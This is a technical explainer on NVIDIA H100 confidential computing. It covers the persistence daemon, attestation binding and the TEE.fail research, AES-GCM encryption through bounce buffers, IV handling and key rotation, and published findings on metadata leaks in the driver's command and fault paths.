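### Why the driver has to stay loaded

On an ordinary server, the NVIDIA driver closes its connection to the GPU when no program is using the GPU, and reconnects when the next program starts. In confidential mode, closing this connection destroys the master secret and all keys derived from it. The GPU then will not open another SPDM session until an FLR has wiped it.

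Nertney says only that this protects user data, but an example shows how. Suppose the company's driver shut down with the weights still in the protected region, and the operator reassigned the GPU to a CVM of its own. If the GPU accepted a new session without a reset, the operator's driver could agree on new keys and use a copy engine to transfer the weights out. The copy engine would encrypt the weights with those new keys, so the operator could decrypt them.

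When the company stopped its model server to install a routine update, the driver would normally destroy the keys if nothing else was using the GPU. Under the rule, the company would then have to reset the GPU, attest it again and reload the weights.

NVIDIA therefore requires users to run a background program called nvidia-persistenced, the persistence daemon. It keeps a reference to the GPU open so that the driver always treats the GPU as in use, and is otherwise idle. The daemon must also keep running. Google Cloud warns that restarting it after enabling one of its persistence options can break the secure connection and force a reboot.

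### Whether the report belongs to this CVM

The company's customers may want proof that their prompts are protected. They are outside the CVM, so they need an attestation from the processor to show what the CVM is running and one from NVIDIA to show the state of the GPU. They also need to know that this particular CVM is using this particular GPU. The GPU's report doesn't establish that because, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains, NVIDIA's GPUs don't bind their attestation reports to a specific virtual machine.

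This matters less inside a genuine CVM, where the driver has agreed on keys with a GPU and can request the report over the same session. The driver therefore has good reason to think that the report describes the GPU that will receive its data. An outside customer can't see the session, so they have to rely on the CVM's software to have connected the report to the session properly, and on the processor's attestation to show that this software is really running. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, the customer can't tell where the GPU report came from.

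In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report using equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The keys let them produce valid-looking attestations for software with no protection. They then tested dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running applications in Intel's CVMs, and found that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both of which relied on dstack, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected.

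The team used a genuine report for a GPU that wasn't doing the work, without breaking the H100 or forging its signature. A nonce can't prevent this because it shows that a report is recent, but not which CVM the GPU is serving.

The processor makers don't intend to fix the underlying weakness. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

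Both positions are defensible if the server is in a well-guarded data centre, where an attacker would struggle to attach equipment to the memory. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain-related networks let anyone join with their own hardware, as long as it passes attestation. These operators have physical access to the machine and may have a financial reason to attack it.

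Some systems try to link the two attestations. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one that places the NVIDIA report in a field of the Intel attestation reserved for user data. Intel's signature then covers both, so the host can't swap in a different GPU report afterwards. This improves security against an operator who controls only the software. However, the field contains whatever the CVM's software put there, and an attacker with a stolen Intel key could sign a false combination.

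The same system requires later attestation requests for a CVM to come from the same IP address, to make it harder to move the CVM or replay its attestation elsewhere. An IP address is fairly weak evidence of location, though, because the operator may also control the network.

Stronger evidence of location could close more of the gap. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the CVM's attestation to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how a machine started. This is meant to show that both come from the same physical server in a trusted data centre, so that an attacker can't relay evidence from one machine to another. A stricter approach is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues say several networks are adopting this along with location checks. Both approaches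 make the customer depend on the building's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

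## How data crosses the encrypted bounce buffer

Once the company has marked the GPU as ready, it can load its model. The program in the CVM calls the same CUDA copy function as it would on an ordinary server, and the NVIDIA driver handles the encryption and the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report that, as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and the newer Blackwell GPUs can exchange encrypted data with a CVM only through bounce buffers.

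### From the CVM to the GPU

Suppose the program copies a 2 MB piece of the weights. The copy goes roughly as follows:

1. The piece starts in the CVM's private memory, where the program can read it as plaintext.
2. CUDA's user-mode driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside each program, picks a channel, which is a queue of work for one of the GPU's copy engines. It looks up that engine's key for data going to the GPU and the channel's next initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key.
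3. The driver calls OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The processor encrypts the piece with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key, which produces ciphertext of the same length and a short authentication tag.
4. The driver places the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer and moves its IV counter on by one.
5. The driver tells the copy engine where to find the ciphertext and where in the compute protected region (CPR) to put the plaintext. These instructions need protection of their own, which the next section covers.
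6. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by DMA.
7. The engine's AES hardware decrypts the data and calculates a tag of its own, using its copies of the key and the IV. If the two tags match, the weights are ready for use in the CPR and the GPU moves its IV counter on. If they differ, the decryption fails with an error.

NVIDIA documents the bounce buffer, the cipher and the tag check. The evidence for OpenSSL's role comes from Gu and colleagues, who followed a lead from an earlier research project, PipeLLM. They wrote a small CUDA program that allocated GPU memory, copied data into it and ran a calculation. They also loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL that recorded every call. The keys in those calls matched the keys the kernel driver had derived for user programs.

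The team could not trace the data further because the CUDA driver is closed-source. They describe their account of how the driver stages the ciphertext and hands it to the copy engine as reasoned speculation. The account is probably right, because Nertney and Mandakolathur outline the same route, and the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, which the team could observe, move other data in the same way.

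The order of events inside the copy engine is less certain. GCM lets a receiver decrypt block by block, but the receiver can't verify the tag until it has processed the last block. An engine without room to hold a whole piece would have to write some plaintext into the CPR before verifying the piece. That would be harmless as long as no program used the data before the check finished.

### From the GPU to the CVM

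Results take the same path in reverse. The copy engine reads plaintext from the CPR, encrypts it with the key for data leaving the GPU, and writes the ciphertext and tag to a bounce buffer by DMA. The GPU then signals that the work is finished. Gu and colleagues report that copy engines can encrypt and sign this signal too, so the host can't fake it. The driver checks the tag, decrypts the result into private memory and returns it to the program.

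The driver should copy the ciphertext into private memory before checking it, for the same reason that the GPU copies its firmware before verifying it. Gu and colleagues saw the kernel driver copy data from the GSP before decrypting it, but they could not see whether the closed-source CUDA driver does the same.

The GPU encrypts and decrypts data with dedicated hardware, while the CVM currently has to use the CPU, according to a reply in *UVM in confidential computing mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Every byte transferred therefore takes CPU time in the CVM, which is the main reason transfers are slower in confidential mode.

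### How AES-GCM hides the data

AES scrambles one 128-bit block at a time under a secret key K. GCM never feeds the weights themselves into AES. It encrypts a series of counter values instead, and combines the results with the weights by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For block number i of a message:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(IV ‖ i + 1)

Pᵢ is the plaintext block, Cᵢ is the ciphertext block, ⊕ means XOR, and E_K means AES encryption under the key K. The sign ‖ joins the 96-bit IV to a 32-bit block counter for the message. The encrypted counter values form a keystream, which looks random to anyone without the key. The receiver generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext, which cancels the first XOR and leaves the plaintext.

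The 32-bit block number limits a single message to just under 64 GiB, so a model that filled an 80 GB H100 would need more than one. In practice, messages are likely to be far smaller. In the copy of NVIDIA's open-source unified memory driver hosted by DragonFly BSD, each buffer for encrypted transfers holds one of the blocks the driver divides memory into. A large transfer is therefore split into many messages, each with its own IV and tag.

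The IV changes the numbers that AES encrypts and leaves the key as it is, although Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the IV mathematically modifies the key. As they describe, if the company sends the same data twice, the two ciphertexts look unrelated, so an observer on the bus can't tell that anything was repeated.

### What the tag adds

With XOR, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, which is a serious weakness here. Suppose the company is running an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A hostile operator who worked out which piece of the weights was crossing would know the plaintext. The operator could then flip the right bits to turn it into any other weights of the same length, and nothing in the encryption would reveal the change. Nertney and Mandakolathur worry mainly about silent errors and say that an attacker who altered encrypted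 traffic would be very unlikely to get a predictable result, which is too reassuring for counter-based encryption.

The authentication tag closes this gap. GCM calculates it as

T = GHASH_H(A, C) ⊕ E_K(IV ‖ 1)

where H is the result of encrypting a block of zeros, C is the ciphertext, and A is the associated data, which the tag protects but GCM leaves unencrypted. GHASH treats the blocks of A and C, plus a final block that records their lengths, as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at the secret point H:

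X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

The multiplication follows special rules that keep every result at 128 bits. Changing any block changes the polynomial, and nobody can compute its new value without H. The second half of the formula masks the GHASH result with an encrypted counter value that depends on the IV. An attacker who altered a message would have to guess the new GCM tag, which is 128 bits at full length.

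Nertney and Mandakolathur call the tag a digital signature, but it differs from the signature on the GPU's attestation report. Anyone with NVIDIA's public certificates can check the report's signature, while only the driver and the GPU share the key needed to check a tag, and either could have produced it. That is enough for a private channel between two parties that trust each other, and a tag is much faster to compute than a public-key signature.

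### What a repeated IV gives away

All of this depends on never using an IV twice under one key. Suppose the driver made that mistake with two messages. Both would get the same keystream S, and an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts to remove it:

C ⊕ C′ = (P ⊕ S) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ S) = P ⊕ P′

For example, the first message has an H (01001000 in binary) where the second has a Y (01011001), and the keystream byte at that position is 10110110. The ciphertexts are 11111110 and 11101111, and neither reveals anything alone. Their XOR is 00010001, which is also the XOR of H and Y. An eavesdropper who knows that the first letter was H can XOR it with 00010001 to get Y.

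A hostile operator could easily know one of the messages, because the company's model answers questions from the public. The operator could send it a long prompt and capture the ciphertext as the prompt crosses to the GPU. If another customer's prompt crossed under the same key and IV, the operator could read the part that overlapped in position with their own prompt.

Reusing an IV would also let the operator forge tags. Two tags made with the same IV have the same mask, so combining them cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. The equation has a limited number of solutions, which the operator could test against other messages. H stays the same for as long as the key does, so an operator who found it could hold back a later message, change it and calculate a tag that the GPU would accept.

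### How two counters stop replays

The simplest way to avoid repeating an IV is to use a counter. McGrew describes this method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. An implementation starts the counter at zero, uses the current value as the IV, and stores the next value after checking that the counter hasn't overflowed. NVIDIA's IVs are deterministic in this sense, so their uniqueness doesn't depend on random numbers happening to differ.

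A sender-side counter prevents repeated IVs but doesn't stop replays. McGrew notes that the recipient of an authenticated message need not check that its IV is new before verifying the tag. Many protocols send the IV with the message. If the host recorded such a message and delivered it again, the tag would still be correct.

The H100 avoids this because the receiver ignores any IV that the sender might supply. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, each end keeps its own counter, and the receiver uses the value from its own counter when it decrypts and checks the tag. Both counters move on by one after each message, so they agree as long as every message arrives once, unaltered and in order. Suppose the GPU has accepted messages 1 to 9 on a channel and now expects number 10:

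| What the host does | What the GPU checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers message 7 again | Tag made with IV 7 against IV 10 | Fails |
| Delivers message 11 before message 10 | Tag made with IV 11 against IV 10 | Fails |
| Drops message 10 and delivers message 11 | Tag made with IV 11 against IV 10 | Fails |
| Changes one bit of message 10 | Correct IV, but GHASH gives a different value | Fails |
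| Delivers nothing | Nothing | The work stalls |

Only the last case goes undetected by the tag, and it amounts to denial of service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

This protection requires the driver to encrypt messages in exactly the order in which the GPU will decrypt them. If the driver encrypts a piece of data in advance and the program then needs something else first, the ciphertext has the wrong IV and the driver must encrypt the data again.

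Gu and colleagues found that all channels on one logical copy engine share the same key for a given direction and privilege level, while each channel keeps its own pair of IV counters. If two channels both started counting from zero, their first messages would use the same key and IV, with the consequences described above. The host could also replay one channel's messages on the other. The channels must therefore count in separate ranges, for instance by reserving part of the IV for a channel identifier.

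### When the IVs run out

Nertney and Mandakolathur give the limit for the 96-bit IV as 2⁹⁶ − 1, after which the IV is exhausted and the software must replace the key. At a thousand messages a second, reaching that limit would take about 2.5 billion billion years.

The real limit is probably lower than this, because NVIDIA (2024) lists IV exhaustion as a known issue that will crash the application in the release notes for the H100's general release. NVIDIA explains there that each virtual copy engine moving data between the GPU and the CPU has a 96-bit deterministic IV, and that transfers will fail once the IV's values run out.

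The way the driver shares keys may explain NVIDIA's warning. Channels on the same copy engine must use separate ranges of IVs, so no channel can use all 2⁹⁶ values, and the part of the IV that counts messages must be shorter than 96 bits. At a thousand messages a second, a 64-bit counter would last more than 500 million years, but a 32-bit counter would run out in 50 days. The warning would be sensible if the counter were close to 32 bits long and very odd if it were close to 64. The figure of 2⁹⁶ − 1 is best read as the number of IVs the format allows under one key, rather than the number of messages a program can send.

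Each message uses one IV regardless of its size. Loading 14 GB of weights in 2 MB pieces would use only about 7,000 IVs, while a model server that copies a few bytes to and from the GPU for every word it generates could use that many in seconds or minutes.

### How much data one key can encrypt

A key also becomes gradually less secure as it encrypts more data, even if no IV repeats. This loss of security depends on the number of blocks encrypted, so the 14 GB of weights would contribute far more to it than the small messages.

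The cause is that AES, under a fixed key, never turns two different inputs into the same output. The counter values all differ, so no block of keystream ever appears twice. In a truly random stream, some blocks would eventually repeat by chance. Among N blocks there are about N²/2 pairs, and two random 128-bit blocks match with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore at most about

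N² / 2¹²⁹

This is also roughly the largest advantage an attacker can get from the absence of repeats when trying to distinguish AES-GCM ciphertext from random data. Security proofs for GCM with 96-bit IVs contain a term of the same form.

An H100 that receives 4 GB/s for a year under a single key takes in about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bytes, or nearly 2⁵³ blocks of 16 bytes. The formula then gives a bound of 2¹⁰⁶ / 2¹²⁹ = 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. The bound grows with the square of the number of blocks, so ten years at this rate under the same key would raise it a hundredfold, to roughly one in 84,000. Keeping it below 2⁻³², about one in four billion, would require a new key every 18 days.

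The H100 already uses 256-bit keys. A longer key would not change the bound, because the bound depends on the block size, which is 128 bits in every version of AES.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because telling ciphertext from random data reveals far less than reading it. An attacker who knows one plaintext block can calculate its keystream block. No other block used the same keystream, so this rules out one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keystream values for each of the others. That barely helps the attacker recover a prompt or a set of weights, and it doesn't reveal the key.

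The example also assumes very heavy traffic. A model server typically loads its weights once and then exchanges much less data. Even if the company reloaded 14 GB of weights every day for a year under the same key, the bound would be only about 2⁻⁵³. Wear is a more realistic concern for programs that stream data to the GPU continuously, such as training on a large dataset or serving a model too big for the GPU's memory.

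### Restarts and key rotation

A new key addresses both limits. Every IV is safe to use again, because only the combination of key and IV has to be unique, and the block count resets to zero.

In the general release of February 2024, getting new keys required shutting down the CVM and starting it again. NVIDIA promised confidentiality up to the limits of SP 800-38D, the US standard for AES-GCM, and told users to restart the CVM after that point. The notes don't specify which limits. The best-known one, 2³² messages per key, doesn't apply to systems that use only 96-bit deterministic IVs, such as the H100.

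NVIDIA also listed the lack of key rotation (replacing keys while the machine is running) as a known issue. It warned that an attacker with physical or administrator access could quietly collect ciphertext and try to break either the ciphertext or the key. Users had to consult the research on heavily used AES keys and decide how large an attacker's advantage they would accept. Few customers are equipped to make that judgement, and those who decide they need a restart have to attest the GPU again and reload the weights.

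By August 2025, NVIDIA had added rotation for some configurations. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in that month's version of the white paper that the software replaces keys automatically and lets users change the default policy. They mention no exceptions, although their paper covers both Hopper and Blackwell. The release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published in the same month are more restrictive:

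| Configuration | February 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Hopper GPU per CVM | No rotation | Rotation available |
| Eight Hopper GPUs in one CVM (protected PCIe mode) | Not in the release | No rotation |
| One Blackwell B200 per CVM | Not in the release | No rotation |
| One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell per CVM | Not in the release | No rotation |

The entry for a single Hopper GPU is an inference from the 2025 notes, which tell users to rotate keys often "in supported modes" and exclude every other mode. A customer who read only the white paper could reasonably expect key rotation on a B200 and not get it.

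Protected PCIe mode had the more serious problem. The 2025 notes still warn that IV exhaustion will crash the application, but now only in this mode, and still advise users to restart the CVM, which interrupts eight GPUs at once. NVIDIA continues to promote the mode. Its *Release Notes* for the first general release of its Confidential Containers design, a tested setup for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines, list the H100 in protected PCIe mode among the supported platforms. Anyone planning to run such a system for months without a restart should check whether their driver version can rotate its keys.

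## How commands, page migrations and faults cross the bus

Before a copy engine can fetch part of the weights, the driver has to give it the ciphertext's address and the plaintext's destination. The driver also sends the GPU management requests, page-table updates, programs and the arguments for each run. The GPU returns completion signals and error reports. This traffic is far smaller than the weights, but it also needs protection, because a host that could forge a page-table update could make the company's model read the wrong memory without altering the weights.

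Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced this traffic in detail, and the team revised some of its conclusions for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* a year later. They found six paths between the CVM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | Unit on the GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management calls | The kernel driver's requests to set up and run the GPU, and the replies | GSP |
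| GSP memory transfers | The kernel driver's own small reads and writes of GPU memory | GSP |
| Fault reports | Details of failed memory accesses | GSP |
| Unified memory operations | Page migrations and page-table updates | SEC2 and copy engines |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to wipe memory that a program has freed | SEC2 |
| CUDA work | The customer's data, GPU programs and launch instructions | SEC2 and copy engines |

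NVIDIA says that command buffers, synchronization signals and error data are encrypted, as well as the customer's data. The team's results mostly agree with this but show gaps on several paths.

### How the team watched the traffic

The test server had two 84-core AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but the team could use only one H100 at a time. They tried two CVMs, one with NVIDIA driver 550 and CUDA 12.4, and the other with driver 570 and CUDA 12.8.

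Researchers logged the drivers' activity inside the CVM, acted as a hostile operator for the management calls, and dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor. This showed which fields the host could read.

The team didn't test these paths on an Intel host, and NVIDIA may have changed some of the details in later drivers.

### Management calls to the GSP

The kernel driver manages the GPU by sending the GSP remote procedure calls, which are requests for another processor to run a function. The team extracted the codes for 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's software development kit and used them to name the calls in their log.

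The calls pass through a block of shared memory with two queues, one for commands and one for the GSP's replies and event notices. The driver encrypts each command in private memory, adds a header that includes a sequence number, an authentication tag and a checksum, and copies both into the command queue. The GSP verifies the checksum and the tag, decrypts the command and runs it. Replies return in the same way, encrypted with a different key, and the driver copies each one into private memory before checking it.

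The encryption covers only the contents of each command or reply. The headers stay in plaintext, as does a table of 129 addresses that gives the locations of the queues. Each queue has a header and 63 message slots. The team could follow the table in their memory dump to find the queues and read the pointers that mark the next slots to write and read. A hostile host could use these pointers to track how many calls NVIDIA's driver makes and which are still waiting, but could not read the calls' contents.

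The host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues argue that this could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder calls, and so partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's work. The checksum is unlikely to prevent this, since anyone can recalculate an ordinary checksum, but the authentication tag might. If these calls use counter-based initialization vectors (IVs), as the copy engines do, a repeated or early call would fail its tag check. The host could then only stall the GPU, which is a denial of service. Gu and colleagues don't present a working attack, so I'd treat the threat to integrity as unproven.

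One recommendation is to encrypt the queue metadata along with the commands. This would make the queue pointers much harder to misuse if the encryption also authenticated them. The host could probably still count messages by watching which pages of shared memory change.

### Small memory transfers

The kernel driver's own small reads and writes of GPU memory go through the GSP, because the PCIe firewall blocks the direct route. For a read, the driver makes a management call, and the GSP encrypts the requested data and places it in a bounce buffer. For a write, the driver puts the encrypted data in the buffer, then makes the same kind of call. The GSP fetches the data and decrypts it into the compute protected region (CPR).

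The team logged every such transfer over the life of a CVM and counted 3,941 writes and 453 reads, each between 8 and 4,096 bytes. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes, they would have totaled only 18 MB, so a model's weights don't reach the GPU this way.

The team found no problem with the encryption here, but transfer times revealed something about transfer size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was spent on the call itself. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so a host that timed the calls could tell large transfers from small ones.

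Gu and colleagues suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays. Neither would hide the length of the ciphertext, which in AES-GCM equals the length of the plaintext, so a host that watched the bounce buffer might still learn the size. It is hard to see how knowing that the driver had moved 4 KB of management data would help someone steal the weights.

### Fault reports

When a program on the GPU uses an address it can't access, the GPU raises a memory fault. The cause may be a bug, such as a pointer past the end of an array. The fault may also be routine, because unified virtual memory (UVM) moves pages between the CPU and the GPU, and the page a program needs may be in CPU memory.

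NVIDIA distinguishes replayable faults, where the GPU can retry the access after the driver deals with the cause, from non-replayable ones. According to a comment in the driver's source code, replayable faults come from the graphics engine and non-replayable faults from the other engines. On an ordinary server, the GPU logs faults in a hardware buffer that the driver can read. In confidential mode, this buffer is inside the CPR, where the CPU can't reach it.

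To find out what replaces it, the team wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused faults. They found that the driver sets up two buffers in shared memory, one for each type of fault, and gives the GSP their locations. The GSP encrypts each report, copies it into the right buffer and notifies the driver. The driver then checks the report's authentication tag and decrypts the report. The tag also covers a field that marks the report as valid, so the host can't change it unnoticed.

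The reports appear to be well protected, but the BAR0 pointer described earlier, which marks the newest report, leaks information. NVIDIA reused registers that normally belong to the GPU's access counters to hold this pointer.

If a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory and UVM keeps moving pages in and out, faults could be common, and the pointer might give the host a rough record of the model's memory use. The team considers faults too rare for this to matter much, which seems right for faults caused by bugs but less so for programs that rely heavily on UVM.

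Research on another NVIDIA chip suggests that such a record could be useful to an attacker. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack on the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA processor with a Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts memory accesses to decide which pages to move to the GPU, and separate partitions of the GPU share the hardware that does this. Through this shared hardware, the attack identified which language model was running in another partition and measured the lengths of its inputs and outputs. A host watching an H100 in confidential mode would see only the fault pointer, and the attack does not show that this pointer reveals enough to be useful.

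### Why ordinary command queues no longer worked

Once the UVM driver knows which page a program needs, it has to order a copy engine to move the page and update the GPU's page tables. It normally does this through a command queue. An older version of NVIDIA's open-source UVM driver shows the parts of such a queue:

- The pushbuffer holds the commands themselves, which NVIDIA calls methods. A batch of commands is called a push.
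- The GPFIFO is a list of entries, most of which give the location and size of one push.
- A put pointer, called GPPUT, marks how far the driver has filled the list. The GPU works through the entries up to that point.
- A tracking semaphore is a number that goes up as the GPU finishes each push. The driver reads it to follow progress.

On an ordinary server, the driver can keep these structures in system memory or on the GPU, because both the driver and the GPU can access either location. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read a queue in the CVM's private memory. It can read one in shared memory, but the host could also read the commands there and change them. The CPR's firewall would protect a queue from the host, but it also stops the driver from writing to the queue.

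The driver could encrypt commands and place them in a bounce buffer for a copy engine to decrypt into the CPR. The copy engine needs a command to do this, so the driver needs another safe way to send the first one.

SEC2 accepts signed commands from shared memory. The driver signs them with a key it shares with SEC2, so the host can read the commands but can't forge them. The driver uses SEC2 to set up queues inside the CPR, then sends later commands through them.

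### How the UVM driver launches its work

SEC2 sets up 16 pairs of queues. Each pair has a work launch channel (WLC), which decrypts and starts commands, and a launch confirmation indicator channel (LCIC), which prepares the WLC for its next job. Gu and colleagues worked out how these channels operate from the driver's code and their logs.

The setup goes as follows:

1. The UVM driver writes a push for SEC2 in shared memory and signs it.
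2. SEC2 verifies the signature. It then sets up the pair's pushbuffers, GPFIFOs and put pointers inside the CPR.
3. The driver repeats this until all 16 pairs exist.
4. The driver sends the parts of each channel's schedule that never change, and a further SEC2 push adds them to the queues.

Each WLC then alternates between two pushes. The first, `decrypt_push`, never changes and only decrypts the second, `run_push`, into the CPR. The driver writes a new `run_push` for every job.

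Suppose a page of the company's data has to move to the GPU, and the driver needs to update the page tables to match:

1. The driver writes the page-table commands and encrypts them with the key for the WLC's copy engine. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer.
2. It writes a `run_push` with the details of this job, encrypts that too and places it in shared memory.
3. The WLC runs `decrypt_push`, which decrypts the new `run_push` into the CPR.
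4. The WLC runs `run_push`. This decrypts the page-table commands into the CPR, adds them to the queue of another copy engine and starts them.
5. The second copy engine updates the page tables. If a job involves moving data across the bus, this engine uses its own keys to protect it.
6. `run_push` also triggers the LCIC, which moves the WLC's put pointer forward by two entries. The next job will then start with `decrypt_push` again.

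The pointer moves by two because each job uses two pushes. On an ordinary server the driver would move the pointer, but here the pointer is in the CPR, which the driver cannot access, so the LCIC moves it from inside the GPU. The LCIC's own schedule never has to change.

The WLC, the LCIC and the second copy engine each update a tracking semaphore as they finish. They encrypt the semaphore values before placing them in shared memory.

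The driver signs the SEC2 pushes but doesn't encrypt them, because they contain only standard commands and no secrets. It encrypts the later pushes because they include memory addresses and show what the UVM driver is doing.

The weak point is the SEC2 queue, which is still in shared memory. The host can read and change the queue's GPFIFO, put pointer and semaphores, and could direct SEC2 to commands the host wrote. SEC2 would reject those commands because the host doesn't have the signing key.

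In 2025 the team classed the attack as denial of service, which is generally out of scope, but in the 2026 version they wrote that it exposes the queue's fields and partly undermines the integrity of execution, and they recommended encrypting those fields as well. The earlier judgment seems fair for commands that the host invents, but the later one would be right if the host could make SEC2 repeat or skip commands that the driver had signed. To prevent repeats, the signature would have to cover something that changes each time, such as a counter. The leak reveals little about the company's model, since the UVM driver uses this queue to set up the other channels and sends its everyday commands through those channels.

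### Wiping freed memory

When a program finishes with some GPU memory, the driver has it wiped so that the next program can't read what was there. This is separate from the wipe during a reset, which protects one tenant from the next. A copy engine wipes the memory on an ordinary server, but in confidential mode the driver uses SEC2, again because SEC2 can check signed commands.

The kernel driver divides a large block of memory into smaller chunks and signs a command to wipe each one. It stores the commands and their signatures in shared memory and notifies SEC2 that work is waiting. SEC2 checks each signature before it fills the chunk with zeros, then updates a semaphore so the driver can reuse the space that held the signature. After the last chunk, SEC2 flushes the GPU's caches and reports that the whole block is clean.

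The host can read all these commands, which presumably show how much memory a program has freed and when. This could help the host work out when the company unloads a model. But it can't redirect a wipe, because the altered command would fail its signature check.

SEC2's reports are less secure. The semaphores cross the bus unprotected because SEC2 can't encrypt and the driver has no key for messages from it. A host could change a semaphore to signal that a wipe had finished when it hadn't. The driver might then give memory that still holds old data to another program. That would weaken the separation between programs inside the CVM, but the firewall would still block the host from accessing the memory. This seems a small risk for a company that runs one model in its CVM. It would matter more if several customers shared the CVM and relied on the driver to keep them apart.

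Older drivers signed the wipe commands with the same key as other SEC2 work. Newer drivers have two keys just for wiping, one for signing and one for encryption, but Gu and colleagues found that the driver never uses the encryption key. They suspect that NVIDIA intends to encrypt the commands later. That encryption wouldn't protect the semaphores, which travel in the other direction. They want NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 can't encrypt.

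### Launching CUDA programs

The company's own work goes through CUDA's closed-source user-mode driver. The team wrote their test program with low-level CUDA functions so they could control each step more finely and see as much as possible. They found that the user-mode driver contacts the kernel driver mainly to initialize, create channels, collect its keys and free memory at the end. It handles the launches in between itself, so the team couldn't observe them.

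The keys offer some evidence. The user-mode driver collects keys for SEC2 as well as for the copy engines, and the team thinks programs use SEC2 much as the UVM driver does. They identified five kinds of material that need protection and suggested how NVIDIA might handle each:

| Material | On an ordinary server | Likely method in confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data, such as weights and prompts | A copy engine fetches it by DMA | The driver encrypts it, and a copy engine decrypts it into the CPR |
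| Machine code of the GPU program | A copy engine loads it when CUDA starts | The same as for data |
| Arguments, such as array sizes and pointers | The driver writes them to memory that both sides can reach | The driver encrypts them, and a GPU unit such as SEC2 fetches and decrypts them |
| Launch settings, such as the number of threads and the location of the code | The GPU's command processor reads them from memory that both sides can reach | The same as for arguments |
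| Command queues | The driver fills them directly | They are in the CPR or encrypted, and SEC2 may start the first channel |

The last column is mostly inferred. The entry for data is well supported, but those for arguments and launch settings are less certain. An ordinary driver can write arguments and settings directly to the GPU, but the firewall blocks those writes, so the GPU probably has to fetch them.

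A host that altered the pointer to the code in the launch settings could make the GPU run the wrong program, even if every program in memory was genuine. NVIDIA had good reason to protect this path, and already had a method in the UVM driver. Gu and colleagues still rate the path's security as unknown, which seems right because they couldn't examine it by reading source code and logging messages, which is how they found the gaps in the other paths.

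### How serious the leaks are

None of the team's experiments recovered weights, prompts or results. The leaks reveal when the driver and GPU communicate, roughly how much data some messages contain, and how far certain queues have advanced. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

Much of this context would be hard to hide from the operator even if the queue headers were encrypted. The host schedules the CVM's processor time and can watch ciphertext arrive in the bounce buffers. For a public chatbot, it could probably estimate how busy the service was from these alone.

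The fields that the host can change need more study, because altering a pointer might do more than stall the GPU and delay the company's work. It might make the GSP or SEC2 skip a genuine command without anyone noticing, and the company could then get wrong results from a GPU that passed attestation. Finding out would require tampering with the queues on a real system and recording the GPU's response.

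### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publishing them. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied publicly. As of August 2026, its acknowledgements page, which credits outside researchers for flaws they found, listed none of the paper's eight authors for 2025 or 2026. NVIDIA may have judged that the leaks were within its threat model, or may have changed something without announcing it.

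The separate keys for wiping memory show that NVIDIA has been working on at least one of these paths. The team had already described those keys in 2025, so the change can't be a response to the published paper. In the August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur still write that anyone in the system can access the shared pages, and that confidentiality holds as long as the data in them stays encrypted. This is consistent with the team's results if "data" means customer data, not queue headers.

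NVIDIA has fixed other flaws in the same software, including two in the Linux version of the UVM driver, CVE-2026-24194 and CVE-2026-24195. Both come from poor input checks, can cause denial of service and have a severity of 7.1 out of 10, according to an advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, on NVIDIA's May 2026 driver bulletin.

Another 2026 flaw, *CVE-2026-24198*, could be more relevant to secrecy. According to MITRE, a skilled attacker could exploit a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, to leak sensitive memory from NVIDIA's Linux driver. MITRE's description doesn't mention confidential computing or the six paths, so there is no reason to think this was one of the team's findings. The flaw still matters to anyone running a CVM, because the driver holds the session keys and handles the company's data before encryption. Updating the driver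 also changes the GSP firmware that comes with it, so the company should check the new attestation measurements before reloading the weights.

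## The operating modes, including protected PCIe for eight GPUs

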